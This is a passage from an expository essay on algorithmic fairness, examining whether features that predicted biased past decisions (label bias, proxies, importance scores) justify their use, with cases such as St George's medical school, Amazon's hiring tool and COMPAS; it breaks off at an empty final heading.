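# Whether a feature that predicted biased past decisions may be used to make new ones

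## How past decisions become the standard a model learns from

Employers, universities, lenders, police forces and hospitals use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, admit, lend to, watch or treat. An analyst builds such a model from a table of earlier cases, with one row per person. Most columns hold facts about the person, and one records what happened, such as whether the firm hired them or the police arrested them again. A program searches for the rule that best reproduces that column from the others, and the organisation then applies the rule to new people. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call this last step a "leap of faith", because it assumes the pattern in the old cases also holds for new people.

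The past decisions a model learns from may be discriminatory. In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London began to screen applicants with a program built on its own staff's past choices. The program matched the staff's evaluations 90 to 95 per cent of the time, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The staff had favoured men and people with European-sounding names, so the program did too. According to the Eticas Foundation, up to 60 people lost the chance of an interview because they were women or had non-European names. In 1988 the UK's Commission for Racial Equality charged the school with racial and sexual discrimination. The program gave weight to facts about applicants because those facts had predicted the staff's choices. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to use them in new decisions.

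### What training minimises

X stands for the features, the recorded facts about a person that a model takes as input, such as exam marks, years of experience or postcode. G is the protected attribute, a group membership that the decision should not depend on, such as race or sex. Y is the target, what the decision-maker wants to know, such as competence, offending or medical need. Y' is the recorded label, what the data contain instead of the target, such as a past hiring decision, an arrest or a medical bill.

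To train a model, an analyst chooses a family of possible rules f, and a program looks for the member of the family with the smallest average error on the n past cases:

(1/n) Σ L( f(xᵢ), y'ᵢ )

Here L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, often the squared difference between prediction and label. Y appears nowhere in the expression. With the squared penalty, enough cases and a flexible enough family, the best rule predicts the average label among people with the same features, written E[Y' | X]. Let B be the gap between label and target, so that Y' = Y + B. Then

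E[Y' | X] = E[Y | X] + E[B | X]

The decision-maker wants the first term. The second term is the part of the past error that the features can predict, and a rule that captures it scores better in training than one that doesn't.

If B is pure noise, unrelated to anything else, the second term is the same for everybody and does little harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that under random error of this kind extra features still, in general, improve predictions of the true outcome. Trouble starts with label bias: a systematic difference between recorded label and target that varies with group membership or with something linked to it. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give a formal version for a group g:

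P(Y = Y' | G = g) ≠ P(Y = Y' | G ≠ g)

The formula means that the label is right more often for one group than for the other. It compares only how often the labels are right, but bias also depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose a firm wrongly rejects 10 per cent of its female applicants and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of its male applicants. Its labels are right 90 per cent of the time for both sexes, so the two sides of the formula are equal, even though every error favours men.

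Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, created label bias on purpose in order to watch it pass into a model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth Y. They then made a biased label Y' by adding b points on average to each man's score and subtracting b from each woman's, with b anywhere from 0 to 2.5. In this set-up the second term of the equation above works out as

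E[B | X = x] = b(2π(x) − 1)

where π(x) is the probability that an applicant with features x is a man. At b = 2, a file that is 95 per cent likely to belong to a man gains 1.8 points. A woman whose file happens to look like that gains them too, and a man whose file looks like a typical woman's loses out.

That formula does not require G to be one of the model's inputs. Isley and colleagues left gender out and gave their models numerical summaries of the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts. A separate model, given only these summaries for one man and one woman, identified the man 99.6 per cent of the time.

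Analysts usually check a model by testing it on past cases they held back, but this does not catch the problem either, because those cases are also labeled with Y'. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that screens job candidates with a model trained on performance reviews, which are often discriminatory, and then runs standard fairness tests on held-back data. The model can pass these tests, but the tests inherit the bias of the reviews.

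### Proxy features

The term "proxy feature" has a broad and a strict definition, which are easy to confuse. Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, contrasts them in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Under the broad definition, a feature is a proxy for a protected attribute to the extent that one can recover group membership from it. Postcode is the familiar example for race in the United States. Under the strict definition, which Sharma traces to the US Federal Reserve, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Years of experience, for example, may differ between men and women but also bear on competence, so it would be a proxy only in the broad sense.

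Sharma objects that the strict test depends on the outcome in the data, so the same feature can count as a proxy in one prediction task but not in another. This dependence causes a further problem when the label is biased, because a feature's apparent independent value may come from errors in the label. The broad sense of "proxy" is safer for general use, though it includes many features that nobody would want to discard.

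Simple correlation can also miss proxies. Sharma gives the example of a yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for a few members of a group and "no" for everyone else. The feature may correlate only weakly with group membership overall, but anyone with a "yes" is certainly a member, and a flexible model can single those people out.

### How analysts measure a feature's importance

Feature importance is a measure of how much a feature contributes to predicting the recorded label. Three versions are in common use.

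- **Regression coefficient.** In a linear model, this is the amount by which the prediction changes when the feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. As Isley and colleagues' derivation makes plain, the coefficients come from the features' covariance with the label, adjusted for the features' covariance with each other.
- **Loss of accuracy under shuffling.** The analyst scrambles one feature's values across people, so that they no longer say anything about the individual, and sees how much worse the predictions get. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as the error after scrambling divided by the error before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means that its error doubles.
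- **Shapley value.** This comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, treat accuracy as the winnings: a feature's score is the improvement it brings when added to a set of other features, averaged over all such sets. In linear regression the winnings are usually R², the share of the label's variance that the model explains, as *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) sets out.

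An invented firm illustrates what these numbers reflect. Half of its past applicants are men and half are women. Competence has the same average and a variance of 1 in both groups. Managers rated every man one point above his true competence and every woman one point below hers. Forty per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women once belonged to a rugby club, which has no bearing on competence. An analyst predicts the ratings from club membership alone. Four in five club members are men, so members' ratings average 0.8 points higher than non-members'. The table gives the three measures for this model and for a second model fitted to true competence, which no real firm could observe.

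| Measure of importance | Fitted to the ratings (Y') | Fitted to competence (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | 0.8 | 0 |
| Error after shuffling ÷ error before | 1.13 | 1 |
| Shapley value (share of R²) | 0.06 | 0 |

Club membership measurably predicts the ratings but does not predict competence. One such feature explains only 6 per cent of the variance in ratings, but adding more of them would reveal an applicant's sex more exactly, until together they explained half of that variance.

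SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is one partial exception to the rule that importance refers to the recorded label. It uses Shapley values to divide up a single prediction instead of the model's overall accuracy. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its coefficient times the person's distance from the average, which gives a rugby player 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6 points. Analysts often average the sizes of these shares over many people, and *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that the calculation needs no labels. But SHAP describes a model already fitted to labels, so the 0.8 still came from the managers.

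A single score for a feature's importance is also less reliable than it looks. Fisher and colleagues show that two models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on quite different features. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports the criticism that a common version of Shapley scores gives a feature zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of every other feature, so an irrelevant feature can score above zero because it is related to other features.

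### Decisions, distorted measures and accurate records

What a high importance score tells a decision-maker depends on how the label came about.

**The label may be a past human decision.** "Hired" records what a recruiter did, while the firm wants to know who can do the job. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) describe recruiters who are slower to see ambition or self-confidence in a woman, which makes past hiring a biased measure of qualifications. A feature's importance then reflects the recruiters as much as the applicants. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) applies the shuffling measure to human decision-makers to find out what they relied on. In *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) warn that tainted examples may teach a model to count real signs of future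 success against a candidate. If the firm uses job performance as its label instead, it has records only for the people it hired, a problem known as selective labels.

The label a model learns to predict may be a distorted measure of the outcome that matters. A court assessing risk wants to know about offending, for example, but arrests measure it imperfectly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Neighbourhood can therefore predict arrest much better than it predicts behaviour. Labels can be distorted even when nobody is prejudiced. Li and colleagues mention the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin, which missed dangerously low levels in Black patients about three times as often as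 in white patients.

**The label may accurately record an outcome that injustice helped to produce.** A lender wants to know an applicant's income, and the payroll data are correct. The income is low because employers rejected the applicant for better jobs on the basis of race. Here Y' = Y and B is zero, so there is no label bias to remove. An objection to using the figure needs other grounds, such as what the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls compounding injustice, which means making a victim of injustice worse off by acting on that injustice or its effects.

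Whether a label is biased depends on what it is supposed to measure. Past salary accurately records what someone earned but is a poor measure of what their work was worth. Medical spending understates the needs of Black patients in the United States, because less has been spent on them than on equally sick white patients. But the chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's book raises the possibility that a health system which predicts spending is trying to cut costs. In that case the label fits the goal, and the goal itself deserves the criticism.

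An analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether a label is mismeasured or accurately reflects an unequal world. Weerts and colleagues stress that the association between a protected attribute and the label looks the same in both cases. The invented firm's ratings would be identical if its managers had judged everyone fairly and the women really were less competent because the firm had never sent them on training courses. The analyst therefore needs evidence from outside the dataset. For medical spending, this might be research on unequal access to care, or a comparison of costs with the number of chronic conditions each patient has.

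Amazon once built an internal hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and most accounts blame prejudice in the company's past hiring. Isley and colleagues point out that a model can also behave this way when its labels are unbiased, if its inputs leave out something relevant to the job that correlates with gender. Their own models showed a similar gender gap when trained on the scores that served as the truth, with no bias added. They rated the male version of an application about 0.64 points (±0.56) below an otherwise matching female version. The gap nearly disappeared in models with a fuller set of features.

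### From "it predicted the label" to "use it"

The disputed inference is that because a feature helped to predict Y' in the past, a decision-maker has a reason to use it on new people. This follows only if several other things are also true.

1. The feature helps to predict Y, given the other features in the model, and does not merely help to predict B.
2. The relationship still holds among the people now facing a decision.
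3. Y is something the decision-maker may properly pursue.
4. Using the feature does not wrong the people it counts against, or at least not seriously enough to outweigh the reason for using it.

The first three conditions together provide a reason, and the fourth bears on whether that reason is good enough. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* relies on the first and third when it says that using predictive criteria seems well reasoned "so long as" what the model predicts is a good proxy for the decision-maker's goals. For the St George's program, the first condition is in doubt. For the loan applicant's income, it clearly holds, so the remaining argument is about the fourth.

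*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examined Title VII, the US statute against employment discrimination. Under Title VII, an employer could defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it predicted future employment outcomes. Data mining is designed to find such correlations. The paper concluded that the statute would appear to accept a correlation, even one that reflected earlier prejudice or flaws in the data, unless someone had a practical way to show that it was spurious.

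## The view that biased decisions make a feature's predictive power worthless as a justification

A model trained on managers' past choices gives high importance to features that help predict those choices. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Barocas and Selbst, makes the best-known case against treating that importance as a reason to use a feature. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) puts the same case more plainly to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination. It describes computers as learning from "examples". With importance scores added, the argument runs as follows.

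1. A program finds the features that best separate the "good" cases from the rest in a set of examples. It takes the examples as ground truth, and an importance score measures how well a feature fits them.
2. The examples are often earlier people's decisions, and some of those people decided partly by race, sex or another group membership.
3. A feature that is commoner in one group can therefore help to predict the decisions, even if it has nothing to do with the quality the decision-maker wants.
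4. So a feature may owe its importance to having tracked the group, and the score does not reveal whether it did.
5. The score alone therefore cannot justify using the feature on new people.

Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A computer trained on those decisions may learn to reject women or black applicants, even though nobody told it to consider sex or race. Similarly, if managers gave disabled employees worse reviews than colleagues who did equally good work, a computer trained on those reviews will learn to treat disability, and anything correlated with it, as a sign of poor performance.

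According to the *Introduction* to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's book, machine learning is attractive because it lets people "defer the question of relevance to the data themselves". An employer who thinks mathematics graduates do well in finance doesn't need to explain why, since the program will find the correlation if there is one. But an analyst can learn from a record of decisions only what the deciders treated as relevant. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach is consistent, but the choice is still arbitrary because sneaker colour does not help to win races. A model trained on this coach's picks would rank sneaker colour as its most important feature and would predict the next team without error.

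### A career gap that predicts hiring but not competence

A hypothetical firm has had 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Half of each group is competent. 20 per cent of As and 80 per cent of Bs have a career gap on their CVs, and within each group these gaps are unrelated to competence. The firm's managers ignored career gaps and hired every competent A, half of the competent Bs and nobody else.

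| | Career gap | No career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 (200 A, 800 B) | 1,000 (800 A, 200 B) |
| Competent applicants | 500 (100 A, 400 B) | 500 (400 A, 100 B) |
| Hired | 300 (100 A, 200 B) | 450 (400 A, 50 B) |
| Share of all applicants hired | 30% | 45% |
| Share of competent applicants hired | 60% | 90% |

Half of the applicants with gaps are competent, as are half of those without, so the difference in their hiring rates, 30 per cent against 45, doesn't show that people with gaps are less able. Among competent applicants, the gap predicts hiring even more strongly, at 60 per cent against 90. But competence is all the firm wants to know, so this extra predictive power doesn't make the gap useful to the firm. It comes from the gap's association with group. The managers hired all the competent As and half of the competent Bs, whether or not they had a gap, so among competent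 applicants in the same group, the gap doesn't predict hiring.

Leaving group membership out of the data, a common precaution, creates the problem here. A model that has all three columns gives the gap no weight, because competence and group fully explain the managers' decisions. If the analyst deletes the group column, the managers' preference for As is still in the hiring records, and the gap becomes the best remaining predictor of it. The model now gives a competent applicant without a gap a 90 per cent chance of being hired, and a competent applicant with one a 60 per cent chance. This is why Barocas and colleagues reject the simple test of whether race or sex is among a model's inputs.

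Suppose the firm uses the new model to fill 500 places from a fresh pool with the same make-up. The model ranks competent applicants without a career gap first, and the 500 of them, 400 As and 100 Bs, fill all the places. That is four As for every B, whereas the managers had hired two. The model also turns away 100 competent As with career gaps, all of whom the managers would have hired. Yet all 500 recruits are competent, so if the firm later checked their performance at work, it would find nothing wrong.

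Real firms measure competence imperfectly, through test scores, references and years of experience. If a link between the gap and hiring remains after accounting for these measures, it could reflect the managers' prejudice or some ability that the managers noticed but the records didn't capture.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's and one of its admissions assessors, wrote the school's program. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 applications a year, and the assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70 per cent of interviewed applicants got an offer, so the first sift mattered a great deal. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues did this sift and designed the program to imitate them, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

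He wrote the rules by hand, whereas a modern program would derive them from the data, but he tuned them for the same purpose. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that he had brought the program to its 90 to 95 per cent match with the selectors by 1979. The editorial calls this figure a correlation, but IEEE Spectrum describes it as the share of cases in which the program and the selectors agreed, which is not quite the same thing. Administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the selectors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

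The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality found that a non-European name could bring a 15-point penalty, and that women were penalised three points on average. *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020) gives a first-hand account of these penalties. In late 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an office where an administrator was running the program, and asked him to enter the same application twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a woman who was not white, which meant rejection. IEEE Spectrum describes points being taken off, but on the screen Collier saw, a higher score was worse. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the commission's two figures.

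Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the commission, which estimated that up to 60 of some 2,000 applicants each year lost interviews.

Some staff had noticed earlier that names and birthplaces affected the score. Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Lowry and Macpherson likewise stress that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. This is correct about where the rules came from, but it defends the program only if the selectors had been right to count names against people. Lowry and Macpherson consider whether a foreign name could be a sign of poor English. They answer that everyone who applied on this form would have had a good command of the language, and that a language test is a better way to check anyway. Their answer makes the case against the program strong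 because it gives a reason to think the names predicted the selectors' prejudice and nothing about who would make a good doctor.

The agreement rate could not have exposed this. If the human selectors would have refused the same 60 applicants out of 2,000, a program without the penalties would have disagreed with the selectors about those 60, or 3 per cent, and perhaps about another 60 who lost an interview to make room for them. The fairer program would therefore have scored three to six percentage points lower on the school's own test.

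Comparing St George's with its neighbours would not have exposed the bias either. Twelve per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, but those percentages mean little without knowing who applied. Nobody knew the racial makeup of the applicants, because the form did not ask about race. The program had still been able to use group membership, though nobody could measure the effect. The commission therefore recommended adding a question about race to the form.

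### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's case is more famous but less well documented. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project. In 2014 Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

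By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They gave little weight to the ability to write particular programming languages, because so many applicants had it. In general, a skill that nearly every applicant has gets a low importance score, however much the job depends on it, because it cannot separate successful applicants from unsuccessful ones.

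Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending terms, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Goodman gives the usual explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. A tool that looks for résumés like those it was trained on is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce, and presumably few Amazon engineers had attended the two women's colleges. This may well be right, but it depends on what the models were trained to predict, which Dastin does not report. If they scored résumés by their resemblance to those of existing engineers, the shortage of women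 would be enough to make the word "women's" lower a résumé's score, even if Amazon had treated every applicant fairly. But if they predicted whether Amazon had hired someone, the shortage alone would not have this effect. Had the company hired 10 per cent of both its male and female applicants, a word that revealed only an applicant's sex would not have helped to predict hiring, however few women applied. For the word to count against applicants, Amazon must have hired women less often than men with otherwise similar résumés. Prejudice would produce that pattern, but so would a difference in qualifications that the data did not include.

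The second possibility is the rival explanation from Isley and colleagues, who show how it works in a linear model. They imagine rewriting each application so that it appears once as a man's and once as a woman's, and then comparing the model's two predictions. The average difference is

sᵀα = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + … + sₚαₚ

where sⱼ is the average change in feature j between the female and the male version, and αⱼ is the weight the model gives that feature. The difference can be large whenever the features that change with the rewriting carry weight, and they can acquire weight without any bias in the labels, by standing in for something the data omit.

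Suppose Amazon's labels had been perfectly accurate records of who could do the job, that only people with experience of running large systems could do it, and that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women had that experience. If the data did not record the experience, and every woman's résumé but no man's contained the word "women's", the model would rate résumés with the word at 40 per cent and the others at 60 per cent. If the analyst then added a column for the experience, the weight on "women's" would fall to zero. In the career-gap example, by contrast, adding a column for competence left plenty of weight on the gap, because the managers had also decided by group.

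So an analyst with complete records could tell the two explanations apart. Isley and colleagues say that in practice they often cause indistinguishable problems, and Dastin's report doesn't establish which one applied at Amazon. Dastin's sources said the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. This suggests that it was bad at detecting ability, but biased labels, missing information or generally poor data could each explain that.

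The argument from biased decisions applies to only one of these explanations, so it matters which is right. If Amazon's data left out relevant experience, the word "women's" did help to predict who could do the job, given the other information the model had. The obvious remedy would be to record the experience. Correcting the hiring decisions would not help, since nothing was wrong with them. A woman who had the experience but got a low rating would still have a grievance, though not that the model had copied somebody's prejudice.

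### How much the argument establishes

Barocas and Selbst make a weaker claim than that predictive power is worthless. They say that examples may be tainted and that a computer can learn from the taint. They do not say that every feature which predicts a tainted decision is itself tainted, and the career-gap example shows that this would be false. The best predictor of the managers' decisions in that example was competence, as they hired 75 per cent of the competent applicants and none of the others. Prejudiced managers can still be good at recognising who cannot do the job. A firm that discarded every feature its biased managers had responded to would discard competence, which is what it was hiring for.

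A high importance score is therefore some evidence in a feature's favour if the earlier decision-makers chose partly on merit, and some evidence that the feature tracks the group if they chose partly by group. The strength of the evidence for each depends on how they made their decisions, which can't be determined from the score. The argument shows that a high score isn't enough to justify using a feature, but it doesn't settle whether any particular feature is a good one.

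Low and negative scores are no more trustworthy, as an addition to the career-gap example shows. Suppose 800 of the Bs and 200 of the As hold a training certificate. Among Bs, 52.5 per cent of holders are competent, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. Among As, 60 per cent of holders are competent, compared with 47.5 per cent of the rest. The managers ignore the certificate and hire as before, so they hire 33 per cent of holders and 42 per cent of everybody else, because most holders are Bs. A model trained on the certificate alone would count it against applicants, and an analyst who trusted the result would penalise people for a qualification that makes them more likely to be competent.

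The argument also gives no reason to reject a feature that predicts an accurately recorded outcome. Barocas and Selbst told the commission about Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would soon leave their jobs. Evolv found that the distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. Whether someone has left is a matter of fact that does not depend on a prejudiced manager's opinion. Other companies kept the feature, but Evolv removed it because where people live in the United States is closely linked to race.

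Barocas and Selbst sort such cases by whether the model is "too good" or "not good enough". A model that has learned from prejudiced decisions is not good enough, and they thought existing US law could, at least in theory, handle it more easily, because an employer must show that a selection method predicts something that matters to the job. Evolv's model was too good, because it accurately reflected an unequal world. They admit they see "no obvious way" to determine how closely such a feature must correlate with a group before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be before an employer may use it despite the correlation. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, made the same admission four years later, and added that accurate decisions will in many cases require factors that correlate with characteristics the law forbids employers to consider.

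## The view that accuracy justifies using a predictive feature

Evolv gave up commuting distance even though it helped predict who would quit. That looks like a mistake if, as many economists and statisticians believe, a decision-maker should use every feature that improves predictions and deal with worries about fairness afterwards. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach and cite the criminologist Richard Berk and the economist Charles Manski among its supporters. The argument for it is that an informative feature improves the predictions, while the program learns to ignore an uninformative one. On this view, nobody needs to know why a feature predicts the outcome or whether it causes it.

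In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani apply this view to race, a very contested feature. They argue that patients of every race do better when doctors take race into account. They give race no special status, because they think doctors should use any feature that changes the probability of illness.

Supporters of the view make four arguments that are easy to confuse: better predictions prevent mistakes, discarding information to protect people can hurt them, unaided human judgement is worse, and random errors in the labels do little harm.

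### Fewer mistakes about individuals

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to test a patient for diabetes. The test imposes a burden of c on the patient in time and inconvenience, and an early diagnosis benefits a diabetic patient by b. If the patient's risk is r, the average net benefit of testing is rb − c, so the test is worth doing when r is greater than c/b. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) uses a published recommendation to test anyone whose risk is at least 1.5 per cent. That cutoff makes sense if the benefit of an early diagnosis is about 67 times the burden of a test.

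Suppose 1,000 patients all have a 2 per cent risk based on their age and weight. The doctor tests everyone and finds 20 cases. A further feature then separates the patients into one half with a 3 per cent risk and another with a 1 per cent risk. If the doctor tests only the higher-risk half, the tests find 15 cases and 500 people are spared a test. Five cases go undetected, but the total gain still rises from about 333 units to 500, where one unit is the cost of one test.

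A general formula lies behind this. If X stands for the old features and Z for the new one, the improvement in average squared error is

E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | X, Z])²] = E[(E[Y | X, Z] − E[Y | X])²]

The right-hand side is the average squared difference between the new predictions and the old. This average can't be negative, so an extra feature never makes the best possible prediction worse, and helps whenever it changes anybody's prediction. In practice, the analyst needs enough data to estimate these averages well, and usually has only the recorded label Y' instead of Y.

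### Who loses when an analyst discards information

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that dropping a feature can harm a disadvantaged group, even though the aim is usually to protect it. They estimated diabetes risk from the age, body mass index and race of about 15,000 American adults. Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. If the analyst leaves out race, a score of 1.5 per cent corresponds to a real risk of about 1 per cent for a white patient and 3 per cent for an Asian patient. Doctors who follow the score will test some white patients who don't need it and miss Asian patients whose risk is up to twice the recommended cutoff for testing.

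The paper proves a general version: under mild conditions, if a protected attribute changes people's estimated risks, no rule that ignores it can bring patients as much total benefit as the best rule that uses it. But its conclusion is more cautious than Manski's. According to Northwestern IPR, the policy institute where he works, Manski holds that "race-free risk assessment would harm patients of all races". The paper accepts that the loss from ignoring race is sometimes smaller than one might expect, and that race-specific scores could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences. It also says that in some cases the legal, political and social benefits of ignoring race may outweigh that loss.

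Corbett-Davies and colleagues find a similar pattern in COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, about 55 per cent of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65 per cent of men with the same score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who treats equal scores equally therefore holds women to a stricter standard. The judge could take sex into account and detain fewer women without making the public less safe. This assumes that the records capture men's and women's offences equally well, since they include only offences that the police and courts learned of.

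Both examples concern the protected attribute itself. The first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) has an example closer to the dispute over ordinary features. A bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants can base its risk scores on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If 20 per cent of borrowers in a mostly black district default, and the bank lends only where the risk is below 10 per cent, it turns down the whole district. Had it looked at credit histories, it might have found that half of the residents had a 5 per cent risk and the other half a 35 per cent risk, and lent to the first half.

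The bank's scores would pass a common test called calibration, which requires that people with the same score default equally often, whatever their group. An incompetent analyst can cause similar harm by accident. Corbett-Davies and colleagues added errors to the recorded age and body mass index of Asian patients and trained a model on the altered data. The model's scores were also calibrated, but they clustered around the group's average, which put 97 per cent of Asian patients above the testing cutoff, compared with 81 per cent when the measurements were accurate.

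The bank example is a good reason to add income and credit history to a model, but not to keep neighbourhood, the feature that caused the harm. Whether neighbourhood still improves the bank's predictions once the model includes the other two is a separate question.

A decision-maker may still want to select more people from a disadvantaged group than the predictions alone would favour. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator", meaning the method that produces the predictions. In their view, it should change only how the decision-maker uses the predictions, for instance by setting a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. In data on college admissions, they found that including race as a predictor could make the admitted class both more equal and better prepared.

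Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, turn this into a theorem. A decision-maker with a limited number of places wants to maximise

Σ ψ_g · E[Y | g, x]

summed over the people selected, where ψ_g is the weight given to a good outcome for someone in group g. The best policy is to rank everyone by ψ_g times their predicted outcome and fill the places from the top. If the weight is 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, and the last A selected has a predicted outcome of 0.5, then the cutoff for Bs is 0.4. The weights affect the cutoffs but never the predictions.

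Deleting a feature on which one group does badly can make it harder to choose among that group's members. Suppose a college ignores whether applicants took advanced mathematics because few schools in poor areas teach it. It may well admit more applicants from those areas, but it can no longer tell which of them took the course. If it kept the feature and set a lower cutoff for those applicants, it could admit the same number and choose the best prepared.

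### Comparison with unaided human judgement

An organisation that gives up on statistical prediction still has to make decisions. Mayson, a legal scholar, points out in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that all prediction uses the past to guess at the future. In an unequal society, a judge's hunches will carry old inequalities forward just as an algorithm will. Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) cites evidence that algorithms are better than judges at predicting which defendants will flee before trial, partly because judges give too much weight to the current charge.

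Rambachan and colleagues add an argument about enforcement. They model a labour market in which a regulator doesn't know which firms are prejudiced or which features of applicants predict productivity. Letting firms consider more features helps unprejudiced firms choose well, but it also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen out the disadvantaged group. The regulator's best available rules look much like existing discrimination law and leave some discrimination in place. If all firms use algorithms and must disclose their data, training procedures and decision rules, the regulator can see which features are predictive. It can then permit all of those features and require prejudiced firms to make the same choices as unprejudiced ones, which eliminates discrimination in the model.

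That result holds only if there is full disclosure and people with the same recorded characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group. The comparison with human judgement also depends heavily on what the algorithm learned from. Whether a released defendant fled is a fact about the defendant, so an algorithm trained on it can learn something that judges don't know. An algorithm trained on the judges' own decisions would not have that advantage. In the career-gap example, the model favoured As even more than the managers had.

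Even where algorithms do better than people, that is a reason to use an algorithm, not to include any particular feature in it. A firm deciding whether to keep commuting distance in its hiring model is choosing between a model with that feature and one without it, not between a model and a human recruiter.

### Whether predictive features keep working on new people

A feature might predict well in the old data but fail on the people who now face a decision. One common proposal is to keep only features that cause the outcome, on the theory that causes keep working the same way when circumstances change, while mere correlations may not hold.

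Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this proposal on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they used published research to sort the features. They called a feature "causal" if it had almost certainly influenced the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to have influenced it. A broader "arguably causal" set also included doubtful cases. Of the 23 features available for predicting income, 4 were causal, and the broader set had 15. They trained many kinds of model on each set with data from one population, then measured the models' accuracy on another. In the diabetes task, for example, the populations differed by race.

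In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were more accurate than the models with only causal features, both on the original population and on the new one. They also lost no more accuracy between the two populations. Even features that can result from the outcome, as high blood pressure can from diabetes, improved predictions for new populations when added to the causal features. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they conclude that populations in datasets like these seldom differ in the ways that would give causal features the advantage.

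This is strong evidence against discarding features merely because they don't cause the outcome. But Nastl and Hardt scored every model on the recorded label. In the diabetes task the label is a diagnosis, which a person can get only by seeing a doctor. One feature is health insurance, which Nastl and Hardt class as a consequence of diabetes because expensive treatment gives people a reason to get insured. Insured people may also see doctors more often, and so be more likely to find out that they are diabetic. If so, insurance partly predicts who gets diagnosed rather than who has the disease. That part would carry over to any new population in which uninsured people also go undiagnosed, and would raise the model's measured accuracy there.

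The test also compared causal features with all features. It did not compare features that track bias with features that don't, so it offers little guidance on which of those two kinds a firm should keep.

### Accuracy about the label and accuracy about the target

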